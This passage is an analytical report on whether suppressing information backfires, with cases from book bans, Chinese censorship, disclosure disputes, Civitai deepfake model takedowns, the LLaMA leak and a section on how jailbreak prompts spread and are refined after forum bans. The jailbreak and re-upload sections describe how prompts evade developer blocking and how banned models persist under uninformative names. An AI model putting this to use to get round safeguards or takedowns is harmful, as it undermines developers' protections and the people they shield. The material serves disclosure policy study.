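The researchers left books on the same subjects as the banned ones out of their main comparison group, in case the publicity had spilled over to them. A general surge of interest in those subjects could therefore look like an effect of the bans. The researchers report similar results from several versions of the analysis, which makes that explanation less likely. George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025) gives their estimate of 90 to 360 extra copies a month on Amazon for each banned book, which is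 not an enormous effect in absolute terms.

A ban in one school district also leaves a book on sale everywhere else, so *q* is close to 1 for most readers, and almost any publicity increases the number who get the book. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that their results do not show what a national ban would do.

The 25 books were also the most frequently banned of the 468 in the data. They received roughly 50% more news articles a month than the others, and more than twice as many tweets. In *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*, Langrock and Spoon describe a study of all 2,532 bans, covering 1,643 titles, that the free-speech group PEN America recorded in the 2021–22 school year. They found that the bans had little effect on Google searches or book sales at the state and national levels. In slides on the same research, Spoon, Langrock and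 colleagues (2023) reported no sign of a backlash or successful censorship nationally.

These results are compatible. If loans of 25 titles rose by 12% and loans of the other 1,618 did not change, the average rise per title would be under 0.2%, which a study of all the bans could hardly detect. Bans may even have reduced some authors' sales and speaking engagements. Many authors surveyed by PEN America, which campaigns against the bans, believed this had happened to them, although they could not say by how much.

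### How blocking Instagram opened Twitter

China's internet filter, the Great Firewall, blocks foreign sites including Twitter and Facebook. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad, but few bother. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the government suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people on the mainland used. In a 2018 study, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts treated the block as a natural experiment.

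They counted Instagram users whose posts carried a location tag in mainland China. The daily number in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so the block drove away 47% of users and attracted no wave of curious new ones. It did reduce the use of Instagram, then. (The true fall may have been smaller, because some people who carried on may have stopped tagging their location.)

The 53% who stayed needed a VPN. In one day, an app called VPN Express went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. People who got past the firewall to look at photographs could also see everything else it blocked. The number of new Twitter accounts in the mainland sample rose by more than 600%. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia articles received about 160,000 more views than in the week before, and some of the largest increases were for articles on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

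The block seems to explain the jump in Twitter use from the mainland better than a search for news about the Hong Kong protests does. Mainland use did not jump in the first two days of the protests, and use in Hong Kong did not jump at all. The newcomers also mostly followed entertainers and sports accounts.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*. It requires only a habit that people want to keep, not anger or an interest in forbidden material. The effect was still visible in July 2017, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among the people who discussed his death on Twitter, about three times as many had joined in the week after the Instagram block as in an ordinary week. About six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was only about half as likely to take part as someone who joined in an ordinary week, but their numbers still increased the total.

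The block may still have been worthwhile for the government, which reportedly feared that pictures of police using tear gas would spread on Instagram. The block roughly halved the audience at the critical moment. The government also made VPNs harder to use over the following months, though it isn't certain that this was a response to the new users.

### Free access that few people used

If China's firewall works mainly by making foreign news expensive or awkward to reach, many people should read that news once access is free and easy. Chen and Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018) with 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already had tools for bypassing the firewall. From December 2015, they gave about two thirds of the rest, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to a fast bypass service worth $25 a month.

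Only 55% of the students who received the subscription to the bypass service and nothing else activated it, while 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video-streaming site activated that within a week. Students who used the bypass service regularly spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of that time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

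Fear does not seem to explain this, because the students knew the service logged their browsing and most of them still used it to visit pornography sites.

Chen and Yang also encouraged a random group of the students to read foreign news. Newsletters about foreign news sites had no visible effect. The researchers then ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the service began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on that site, and continued reading it after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it. Demand was therefore low but could be raised. A burst of publicity around a ban might raise it in the same way, although the experiment did not test that.

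Some evidence from the same students suggests that blocking a publication can draw attention to it. In April 2016, China blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of the country's leaders. Students who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading the magazine, even though they had largely ignored the foreign newspapers that the government had blocked long before. This Streisand effect was an observation outside the study's randomised design.

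The experiment provides less evidence about committed users because it set aside the 331 students who had already got past the firewall. These students made up 22% of the sample at the more prestigious university. The finding that hardly anyone used free access to read censored news therefore applies to students who had not sought access before.

### Friction

Roberts argues that much Chinese censorship works by *friction*, which means making information take a little more time, money or effort to reach. She compares it to a tax on information, according to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. The material remains available, but most readers give up on a page that loads slowly or needs a VPN because they can easily find something else to do. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, she adds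 that friction redirects people without making it obvious that censorship is affecting them.

Friction often works better than an abrupt removal, perhaps because readers are less likely to recognise it as censorship. Readers who see an official notice that a page is forbidden learn that the page matters and who wants it hidden, but they learn neither from a slow connection, since connections are often slow. *Fear or Friction?*, UCI Law's announcement of a talk by Roberts, summarises her finding that people who are aware of censorship often look for more information and think less of the government, while small obstacles that the public doesn't notice stop information from spreading.

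Friction deters people much less when they badly want something. VPN downloads spiked in 2015 when people were desperate for news after a chemical explosion in the city of Tianjin. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found a similar response to the pandemic. In these cases, a crisis, not a new restriction, created the demand.

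A conspicuous ban doesn't always provoke a backlash, either. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) found an immediate but short-lived benefit among social media users who had interacted with the two outlets. The number of people supplying pro-Russian content grew in the EU after the ban, but it grew faster outside the EU, so the study gives no reason to think that the ban caused the increase.

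Making material slightly harder to find mainly puts off casual users, as Reddit's quarantines did. Someone willing to search for an hour for a working jailbreak will hardly notice the difference.

### Resentment is harder to measure

Researchers have less evidence on whether a restriction makes people angrier or less cooperative. Ribeiro and colleagues cite studies that matched people banned from Twitter with accounts of the same name on Gab, a rival platform. After the bans, these people posted more, and their posts were more toxic. Resentment is a plausible explanation, but so are selection and Gab's looser rules. Someone who opens a Gab account under the same name is probably more aggrieved than a banned user who gives up, and Gab tolerates language that Twitter would remove.

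The same doubt applies to the unusually toxic newcomers who joined Kiwi Farms during the campaign against it. Thomas and Wahedi found better evidence of a short-term backlash on Facebook, because they had a comparison group, but the backlash involved only the people closest to the removed members.

For hazardous research, it matters most to keep the trust of the people who find flaws. A researcher who reports a flaw and receives a legal threat has less reason to report the next one. Confidentiality terms that indefinitely bar people from discussing the jailbreaks they find might also discourage reporting, though nobody seems to have measured this.

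### A decryption key on Digg

In February 2007, a member of Doom9, a forum for video hobbyists, posted a 32-character decryption key for AACS, the copy protection used on Blu-ray and HD DVD films. In April, the consortium that licenses AACS began sending legal notices to websites that carried the key. By then, it had been available for about two months to anyone with the skill to use it.

One notice went to Digg, a site where users voted on which news stories to feature. On 1 May Digg began deleting posts that contained the key and closing the accounts of people who reposted it. Users filled the front page with the key, and that night Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting it. People also printed the key on T-shirts, and one man set it to music. According to press reports from that week, Google returned about 9,400 results for the key on the afternoon of 1 May, nearly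 300,000 the next morning and almost 700,000 by that Friday.

The legal notices made the key famous without delaying hobbyists. They probably did less harm than those numbers suggest, because using the key took extra software and some expertise, and most of the people who copied it did so in protest. The consortium also issued a new key for future discs. This did not publicize the old key as the notices had, but it brought little delay, because hobbyists found the new key in May, shortly before the first discs that used it went on sale.

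### A cancelled talk about Boston's fare cards

In August 2008, three MIT students planned to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference, about weaknesses in the fare cards used on Boston's public transport. They said they would leave out the details someone would need to travel free. Other researchers had already published serious criticisms of the type of chip in one of the cards. The transit authority sued two days before the talk, and the next day a federal judge temporarily barred the students from revealing anything that would help people attack the fare system.

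The students cancelled the talk, but the conference had already given attendees discs containing their slides. MIT's student newspaper put the slides online. The authority had also attached the students' confidential report on the weaknesses to its public court filings, and the report contained information that was not in the slides.

The authority wanted about five months to deal with the problem, but the order lasted ten days. On 19 August a different judge refused to extend it, finding that the computer crime law the authority relied on probably did not cover giving a talk. The authority gained almost nothing from the order, because the slides were already circulating before the first hearing. It later dropped the case, and the students agreed to help it improve the system.

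### The immobiliser paper that stayed unpublished

Megamos Crypto is an electronic immobiliser, which stops a car from starting unless the right key is present. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in it. They told the chip's manufacturer in late 2012 and planned to publish at the USENIX Security conference in August 2013. Volkswagen, whose group had fitted the system to many of its cars, asked the High Court in London to stop the publication.

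The disputed algorithm was not wholly secret, because the researchers had worked it out from software that had been on sale online since 2009. The judge still granted a temporary injunction in June 2013. He suspected that the software had a dubious origin, and he gave more weight to the risk to millions of cars than to the researchers' freedom to publish in full. They had been unwilling to publish a version without the algorithm.

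Newspapers in several countries reported the injunction, so many people learned that the weakness existed. The paper itself does not appear to have leaked, so Volkswagen gained two years before the details became public. The paper came out in August 2015, after a settlement, with one sentence removed.

The benefit of those two years is less clear. Fixing a car already on the road meant replacing hardware, which few owners would have done. Anyone able to analyse the software as the researchers had could have found the weaknesses in the meantime. The injunction probably helped most against thieves who could follow a published method but not devise one, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in their Goldilocks zone.

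In terms of the earlier calculation, legal action raised *k*, the number of people interested, in all three disputes. It backfired most clearly with the AACS key because *q* hardly fell. With the immobiliser, *q* for the unpublished paper stayed close to zero until 2015, so the publicity did not spread the paper.

### Why famous backfires cannot give a rate

Reports of suppression drawing attention long predate the internet. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a journal note from October 1877, reported that sales of a book in England had risen from 500 copies to about 125,000 after an indictment. The book was almost certainly *Fruits of Philosophy*, a work on birth control that Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh had republished that year to challenge the law. They were not typical targets of suppression, because they wanted a prosecution and knew how to use one.

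The larger difficulty is that journalists are far more likely to report a suppression attempt if it backfires. Suppose that organisations try to suppress 1,000 items and 20 of the attempts backfire. Journalists write about half of the backfires, which gives 10 stories, and about one in 200 of the other attempts, which gives 5. A reader who collects all 15 stories would find backfires in two thirds of them, although only 2% of the attempts backfired. Collecting more stories would not correct this, because journalists would have selected those in the same way.

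A good test of whether suppression draws attention starts from a list of suppressions, including those that drew little notice, and tracks what happened to each. Langrock and Spoon did this for book bans and found no general rise in interest. Ribeiro and colleagues used news headlines to find banned influencers, so their sample leaned towards bans that attracted publicity. Even so, the initial rise in attention was followed by a large fall. Someone who looked only at the first few weeks would have counted many of these bans as backfires.

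No such list exists for technical material. Companies do not publish the requests that researchers quietly accepted, and a researcher who agreed to drop a paper may be obliged not to mention it. The three technical cases can show how suppression fails or succeeds, but not how often it does either.

### What raises the risk

The evidence is strongest that suppression draws attention when people already want the material. The Instagram users who got round the block had received more likes and comments before it than those who gave up. The Beijing students had no habit of reading foreign news, and mostly ignored it when given free access. A good substitute reduces the pressure to get round a block. Instagram had no close Chinese equivalent, and Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects to be weaker where people can easily switch to something the government permits.

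Sudden and visible action also raises the risk, though less reliably. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it in 2014, perhaps so that people would gradually stop using it without ever having a sudden reason to get a VPN. But the EU's ban on Russian outlets was abrupt and public, and it produced no clear backlash. Visibility probably matters most when people already want the material or first hear of it from the announcement, as with the lesser-known authors.

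Most of the evidence on how the item itself affects its spread comes from the technical cases. A 32-character key fits in a headline or on a T-shirt, so people could spread it without understanding it. A research paper on an immobiliser is much longer, and few readers could reconstruct it from a summary. But anybody can copy a long file once it is online, so whether copies already exist probably matters more than length. The slides about Boston's fare cards were not especially short, but they still got out because the conference had already handed them out.

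The least certain of these conditions is that people think the suppressor is protecting itself. Digg's users plainly thought the film industry was defending its profits, and that seems to have motivated them. But people who resent suppression can spread a document only if they have a copy. Volkswagen also had a commercial interest in keeping the paper private, and many computer scientists objected to the injunction, yet the paper stayed private because the only people who had it were bound by the order or chose to respect it.

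## What happened to AI models and prompts after removal

In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Unlike the immobiliser paper, these models had already spread widely. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever its original host does. Among the removals that researchers and journalists have tracked, this one most resembles an attempt to withdraw a hazardous AI result after publication.

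### Small files that imitate one person

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. Together, these models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times. Not all the people imitated were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 models of real people and found that 96% imitated women. Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its site, but it did not explicitly prohibit models that could make them.

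About 80% of the celebrity models were LoRAs (short for low-rank adaptation), which are small add-on files for a general image model. The general model contains large grids of numbers. Instead of retraining a whole grid *W*, the method leaves it unchanged and learns two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a *B* with 8 columns and an *A* with 8 rows hold 16,000 between them. The add-on is therefore easy to copy, and it works with anyone's copy of the general model. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials for making one with as few as 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, so someone who can't find a deleted model can often make a replacement.

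The top 100 models averaged about 14,300 downloads each, compared with 433 for all the celebrity models. A single surviving copy is enough to bring a model back, so takedowns are less likely to last for popular models. If one in 1,000 downloaders later uploads the file again, a model with 20 downloads has a 2% chance of returning, one with 433 has a 35% chance, and one with 14,300 is almost certain to return.

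### The rush to copy

Civitai blamed the ban partly on pressure from payment processors and partly on new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed their models. Users had started organising an archive on Discord earlier that month, when Civitai signalled that its rules would change, and some shared software for copying models in bulk.

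By July, a reporter had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI models. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The list of deleted models came from Wagner and Cetinic (2025), whose *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* drew on data about 231,252 Civitai models. Their figure of 50,000 is plausible because users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024, and at that rate the earlier count would have grown to about 46,000 by the time of the ban.

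About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The true share that survived was probably higher, because people were still uploading and the count left out other sites and private collections. The archivists may also have saved the popular models first, though nobody has published a breakdown of which models came back. If they did, that tenth could meet much more than a tenth of the demand, because before the ban the top 100 made up 0.3% of the celebrity models but almost 10% of the downloads.

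Some copying began before the ban. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites' rules restrict, mostly sexual images. They found 23,947, including 8,318 on an archive site that collects models from other hosts. That archive accounted for 62% of the models newly listed in April 2025. Most of its additions that month came on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules.

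This looks more like duplication than the migration Wang and colleagues describe. They suggest that developers were choosing a less moderated site, but every model they found on the archive was a mirror of one from another site, and the number of new models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

If Civitai had given no notice of the ban, archivists would probably have saved fewer models, since they would have had less time to copy them. But the ban could not have removed copies that people already had. In July, members of the Discord group were still finding and sharing models that Civitai had removed, presumably from their own or other people's computers.

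### What Hugging Face did next

The archivists gave the files on Hugging Face uninformative names, so searching the site for a celebrity's name did not find them. Users had to know about a separate website that listed which person each file imitated. This hindered casual users, but it also made the files harder for moderators to notice.

A week after the 404 Media report, the models were still up. In July 2025, Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face a list of links, and the company removed some of the models but did not ban the most prolific uploaders (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). One model had been available for almost five months. It must have been uploaded before the May ban, so the ban cannot have displaced it, although *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents the delay as Hugging Face's slowness in removing re-uploaded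 Civitai models despite repeated requests.

Hugging Face later changed its terms under pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety says that account holders must now take steps to stop people using their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and that Hugging Face must enforce this requirement when it learns of a breach. The announcement does not mention sexual images of adults, who are the subjects of most of the Civitai models.

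In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face had removed some of the tools journalists had identified a year earlier, but many others remained. Most of the uploaders still had accounts, although some or all of their files were gone. On 30 July, Senator Margaret Hassan sent Hugging Face a letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), asking it to say by 20 August how many such tools it had found and how many it had removed. Hugging Face does not seem to have replied publicly, so nobody outside the company can say what share of the re-uploaded models remains.

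The senator was responding to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of apps that run on Hugging Face's own site. It found that only 3% of the apps showed any sign of checking the images they produced. Hosted apps are a separate problem from downloadable files, and an easier one to deal with, because the host can switch off an app for everyone at once.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks in October 2026 but left up others that their makers advertised in much the same way. The creator of the deleted model still had several other models on the site. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code but do not settle how to treat a general model whose safeguards somebody has removed.

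These events reflect Hugging Face's enforcement as much as the durability of copied files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Removing those collections would have broken many download links at once, but the archivists might have restored them from spare copies, since two of the collections held the same 9,982 files. Hosts could also share *hashes*, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to recognise a banned model under a new name, but a hash only identifies exact copies. No host has yet tried thorough, sustained removal and published the results.

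### Links that still worked on 4chan

Early in 2026, deleted models were still circulating on 4chan's board for sexual requests, where Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had measured a rise in posting. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from the board over 41 days. They followed links to 4,216 AI models that were still accessible, of which 1,451 were described as being for explicit content. Of these explicit models, 98.7% were shared through one archive site, which the researchers chose not to name. Among the models shared through that archive, 63.0% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

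It would be easy to read the 63% as a survival rate, or to confuse it with two other percentages about deleted models.

| Percentage | What it is a share of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | At least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted | Models a reporter found again on Hugging Face by July 2025 |
| 12% | 8,318 restricted-purpose models on an archive site in May 2026 | Models that Civitai had removed |
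| 63% | Models that 4chan users shared through an archive and that still worked in early 2026 | Models that their original host had deleted at least once |

Only the 10% figure is based on a list of deleted models and measures how many came back. The other two are based on models that were still available. If the 63% refers to the explicit models, about 900 of the roughly 1,430 shared through the archive had been deleted elsewhere. That number would be the same whether the original hosts had deleted 1,000 models or 50,000, as long as 900 survived. The researchers counted only working links, and a model that vanished completely would have left at most a dead one.

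The 63% is also probably higher than the share for the whole archive, because people have more reason to share an archive link when the original page is gone. Wang and colleagues found a much lower figure, 12%, which fits this explanation, although they may have studied a different archive and they counted a wider range of models.

Cui and colleagues conclude that model-sharing sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models from being published, because deleting them later is unreliable. Their data show that deletion was far from complete, but cannot show how many people it deterred, because anyone who looked for a model, failed to find it and gave up would not appear in a sample of working links.

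The 4chan data also suggest that many users no longer need these models. About 56% of the fake images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, and newer tools can work from a single photograph. A model of an actress doesn't help someone target a classmate, so even removing every copy of the Civitai models would not have prevented that abuse. On the sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, posting stayed above their forecasts, on average, through a period that included the Civitai ban. The ban may have slowed the growth in posting, but it did not end it.

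### Whether obstacles still help

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once some harmful models are in circulation, because making misuse harder reduces it even if determined people find a way. Their main evidence concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of image models. Stability AI trained version 1 on web data that included pornography, then filtered out adult content before training version 2. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 and only 186 of version 2.

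That is a fall of more than 99%, but version 2 was also unpopular for other purposes. The researchers report a ratio of sexual to non-sexual variants of 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. This implies that non-sexual variants also fell by almost 99%, from about 76,000 to about 900. Some people avoided version 2 because of the filtering, so the two falls are connected. The ratio fell by about 60%, which may be a fairer guide to how much the filtering discouraged sexual use among people who adopted the model.

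People could keep using version 1 after Stability AI filtered sexual content out of a later version. The company seems to have stopped this filtering by the time it released a successor, SDXL, in 2023. SDXL later became the most common base for the add-on models shared on 4chan. Leaving a capability out of a release can work better than deleting it afterwards, but the benefit depends on what else people can get.

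### DeepNude and LLaMA

DeepNude was a program that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nude pictures. Its anonymous creator withdrew it in June 2019, soon after the news site Motherboard reported on it. Copies were already circulating, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed several versions that summer. In 2020, the security company Sensity reported that users of a Telegram bot had publicly shared fake nude images of about 100,000 women. Sensity believed the bot used DeepNude's code. Kamachee and colleagues cite a campaign group's 2023 report that GitHub was still hosting DeepNude code.

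In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, a form of tiered access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

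The leak shows that tiered access can fail quickly when many people receive a complete working file, since only one of them has to share it. It is weaker evidence about schemes that give a few vetted people a description or supervised access. There is no good estimate in either case of how much harm followed, or how much of it would have been avoided if the original had stayed private.

### Jailbreak prompts

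A jailbreak prompt is even easier to copy than an add-on model because it is usually just text. But except against open-weight models, it is less durable, because a developer can block a known prompt on its own systems.

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum where people shared jailbreak prompts. No one seems to have measured the ban's effect. Studies of Reddit's earlier bans are a poor guide because they mostly counted posts and hateful language, not how many people obtained something that worked.

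The evidence on where prompts come from is better. In a 2024 study, the computer scientist Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. r/ChatGPTJailbreak was only one of their 14 sources, which also included other Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites that collect prompts. Over the year, people shifted from sharing prompts in discussion communities towards sharing them on the collecting websites. That was two years before the ban, so when it came, many users already had other places to find prompts.

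Prompts also changed as they circulated. Shen and colleagues sorted similar prompts into 131 groups and found that many were variations on earlier ones. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. A ban is least likely to stop committed users like these, and their rewritten prompts may still work after a developer blocks the originals. One of the most effective prompts in the study had been online for over 240 days, so developers did not always block even well-known prompts quickly.

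Some people could write jailbreaks without help from a forum. In another 2024 study, Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to write their own and found that participants often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. Liwei Jiang and colleagues identified about 5,700 distinct groups of jailbreak tactics that year in records of real conversations with chatbots. Both studies used models that are now old. A working prompt is harder to reinvent for the newer systems that take AISI's experts longer to break, so a public copy is more valuable.

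The ban may therefore matter more for the best-defended models than the older research implies. If only a few skilled people can write a working prompt, closing a forum where they share it for free could keep it from many casual users, at least until somebody posts it elsewhere. If the model is weakly defended, users who lose the forum can try another website or write their own prompt.

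## What publication gives attackers and defenders

Studies of moderation seldom measure what the public loses when platforms remove slurs or fake nude pictures, because hardly anyone needs them. Research results are different because the people who could fix a problem may need the same details as the people who would exploit it. For example, a developer may need to see a jailbreak in order to block it.

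### What each side learns

Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone describes the attackers who gain most from a publication. They set out a wider framework for comparing attackers' gains with defenders' gains. Publication does little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, or who lack the expertise or equipment to use it.

Defenders, like attackers, gain nothing from being told what they already knew, and they also need a remedy. Publication helps them more if it prompts more people to look for a remedy, if a good one is possible, and if that remedy can reach everyone at risk. For example, a website's owner can protect all its users by changing the code once, but fixing a flaw in a type of door lock takes a locksmith at every door.

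Researchers often argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, so that labs can't all use each other as an excuse. This exclusion is debatable, because if a competitor really is about to publish the same result, a lab that withholds it gains only a few weeks, whatever the field ought to do. The question about the whole field suits a journal or conference, which sets rules for many authors, better than one team with one result.

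The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of AI labs. These benefits could make a publication worthwhile even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

### Borrowing from software security

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version that August to show that partial secrecy was futile. One of them also drew on software security, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. OpenAI released the full model in November.

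A short delay before publication suits software flaws because developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Flaws are also so plentiful that attackers may well find any particular one themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that much AI misuse works this way, because it often exploits how people deal with one another. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice to deceive a company over the phone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up and which no update can change. Warning people that any recording might be fake also does harm if they then stop believing genuine ones.

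Software that detects fakes only partly protects against them. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to help detect them. When they used their detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Detecting imitated voices could mean monitoring everyone's phone calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from examples, not measurements, and they wrote before today's chatbots existed. A jailbreak for a hosted model is more like a software flaw than like voice imitation, because the developer can block it for every user at once. Their concern about publishing applies better to jailbreaks for open-weight models. Findings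 about dangerous capabilities fall in between, because a developer can add safeguards to its own hosted model but can't remove the same ability from models people have already downloaded.

### How long a secret lasts

A simple model shows what an embargo can buy. Suppose that rediscovery and leaks together occur at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that a result is still secret after *t* years is $e^{-rt}$, and adding up those chances over an embargo of *T* years gives the average period of secrecy:

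$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-rT}}{r}$$

| Rate per year | Three-month embargo | One-year embargo | Five-year embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91 days | 354 days | 4.3 years |
| 0.2 | 89 days | 331 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 81 days | 231 days | 1.0 year |
| 4 | 58 days | 90 days | 0.25 years |

At a rate of 1 per year, a three-month embargo provides about 81 days of secrecy on average, but a five-year embargo provides only about one year. Extending the embargo by a day adds almost a full day of secrecy at the start and about ten minutes after five years.

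Defenders who aren't told the result early have to wait until the embargo ends. The time during which some outsider has the result and these defenders don't averages about 11 days with the three-month embargo and about four years with the five-year embargo.

To compare the two effects, suppose that a year of secrecy prevents harm worth *b*, and a year's delay costs defenders *c*. The best embargo ends when another day of it would cost as much as it saves:

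$$b\,e^{-rT}=c \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad T^*=\frac{\ln(b/c)}{r}$$

If the benefit of secrecy is twice the harm from delay and *r* is 1, the best embargo lasts about eight months, and an embargo longer than 19 months is worse than publishing immediately. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the best embargo lasts 2.3 years. If the harm is greater than the benefit, publishing immediately is best.

The answer depends heavily on *r*, which nobody has measured for AI results. For software, two 2017 studies give rough estimates. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and estimated that other people publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year, which implies a rate of about 0.06. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws and found that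 between 15% and 20% had a second discoverer within a year, a rate of roughly 0.2. Both figures are probably too low for this purpose, because an attacker who finds a flaw has good reason not to tell anyone.

The rediscovery rate also changes over time. Among the Android flaws that Herr and colleagues studied, 20% had been rediscovered after 90 days and only a little over 21% after 120. Patches may explain the slowdown, since people stop reporting a flaw once it is fixed. Or some flaws may be much easier to find than others. In that case, a result that has stayed secret for two years is probably hard to rediscover, and worth protecting for longer than the model implies. But better research tools raise the rate over time by making old secrets easier to rediscover.

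A result is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each recipient has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, ten recipients add 0.1 to *r* and a thousand add 10. With a thousand recipients, even a result that nobody could rediscover would stay secret for only about five weeks on average. Meta's LLaMA weights, which went to many researchers, leaked after about a week.

In the model, a secret is lost once a single outsider has it. This assumption suits a method that one capable attacker could use to cause a disaster. For a flaw that can be fixed, it is more useful to know the chance that the fix is ready before any outsider learns of the flaw. If the fix takes *F* years, that chance is $e^{-rF}$. When *r* is 1 per year, the chance is 96% for a fix that takes two weeks, 37% for one year, and under 1% for five years.

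### Disclosure, patches and attacks

Keeping a flaw secret may also delay the fix, if vendors are slow to act without public pressure. In 2010 Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang reported that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Other evidence on this is confusing. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalysed data that the same four researchers had shared on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws, perhaps because people reported the most dangerous ones privately and vendors patched those first. After adjustment for severity and other factors in the post's analysis, privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch than publicly disclosed ones, or 63% longer in a later version.

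The coefficients it prints for the 35% figure seem to mean the opposite. The post used a Cox model, which has the form

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here *h* is the rate at which vendors patch flaws that are still open after *t* days, and *x* is 1 for a privately reported flaw and 0 for a public one. The post's average value for $\beta$ is about 0.3, so private reporting multiplies the patching rate by about 1.35 and shortens the wait. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that vendors patched privately reported flaws faster than public ones in 2001 and 2002, but more slowly in 2003. According to the post, the model also fits very poorly. The 2010 estimate is therefore the better evidence that publicity speeds up patches, but it is old and this reanalysis doesn't support it.

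Patches can attract attacks. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that software flaws with a published patch drew more attacks on average than secret flaws or public, unpatched ones. Patching a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, probably because a patch shows attackers where to look and many users are slow to install it. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. Keeping a flaw secret until its patch is released therefore protects people who update promptly better than those who don't.

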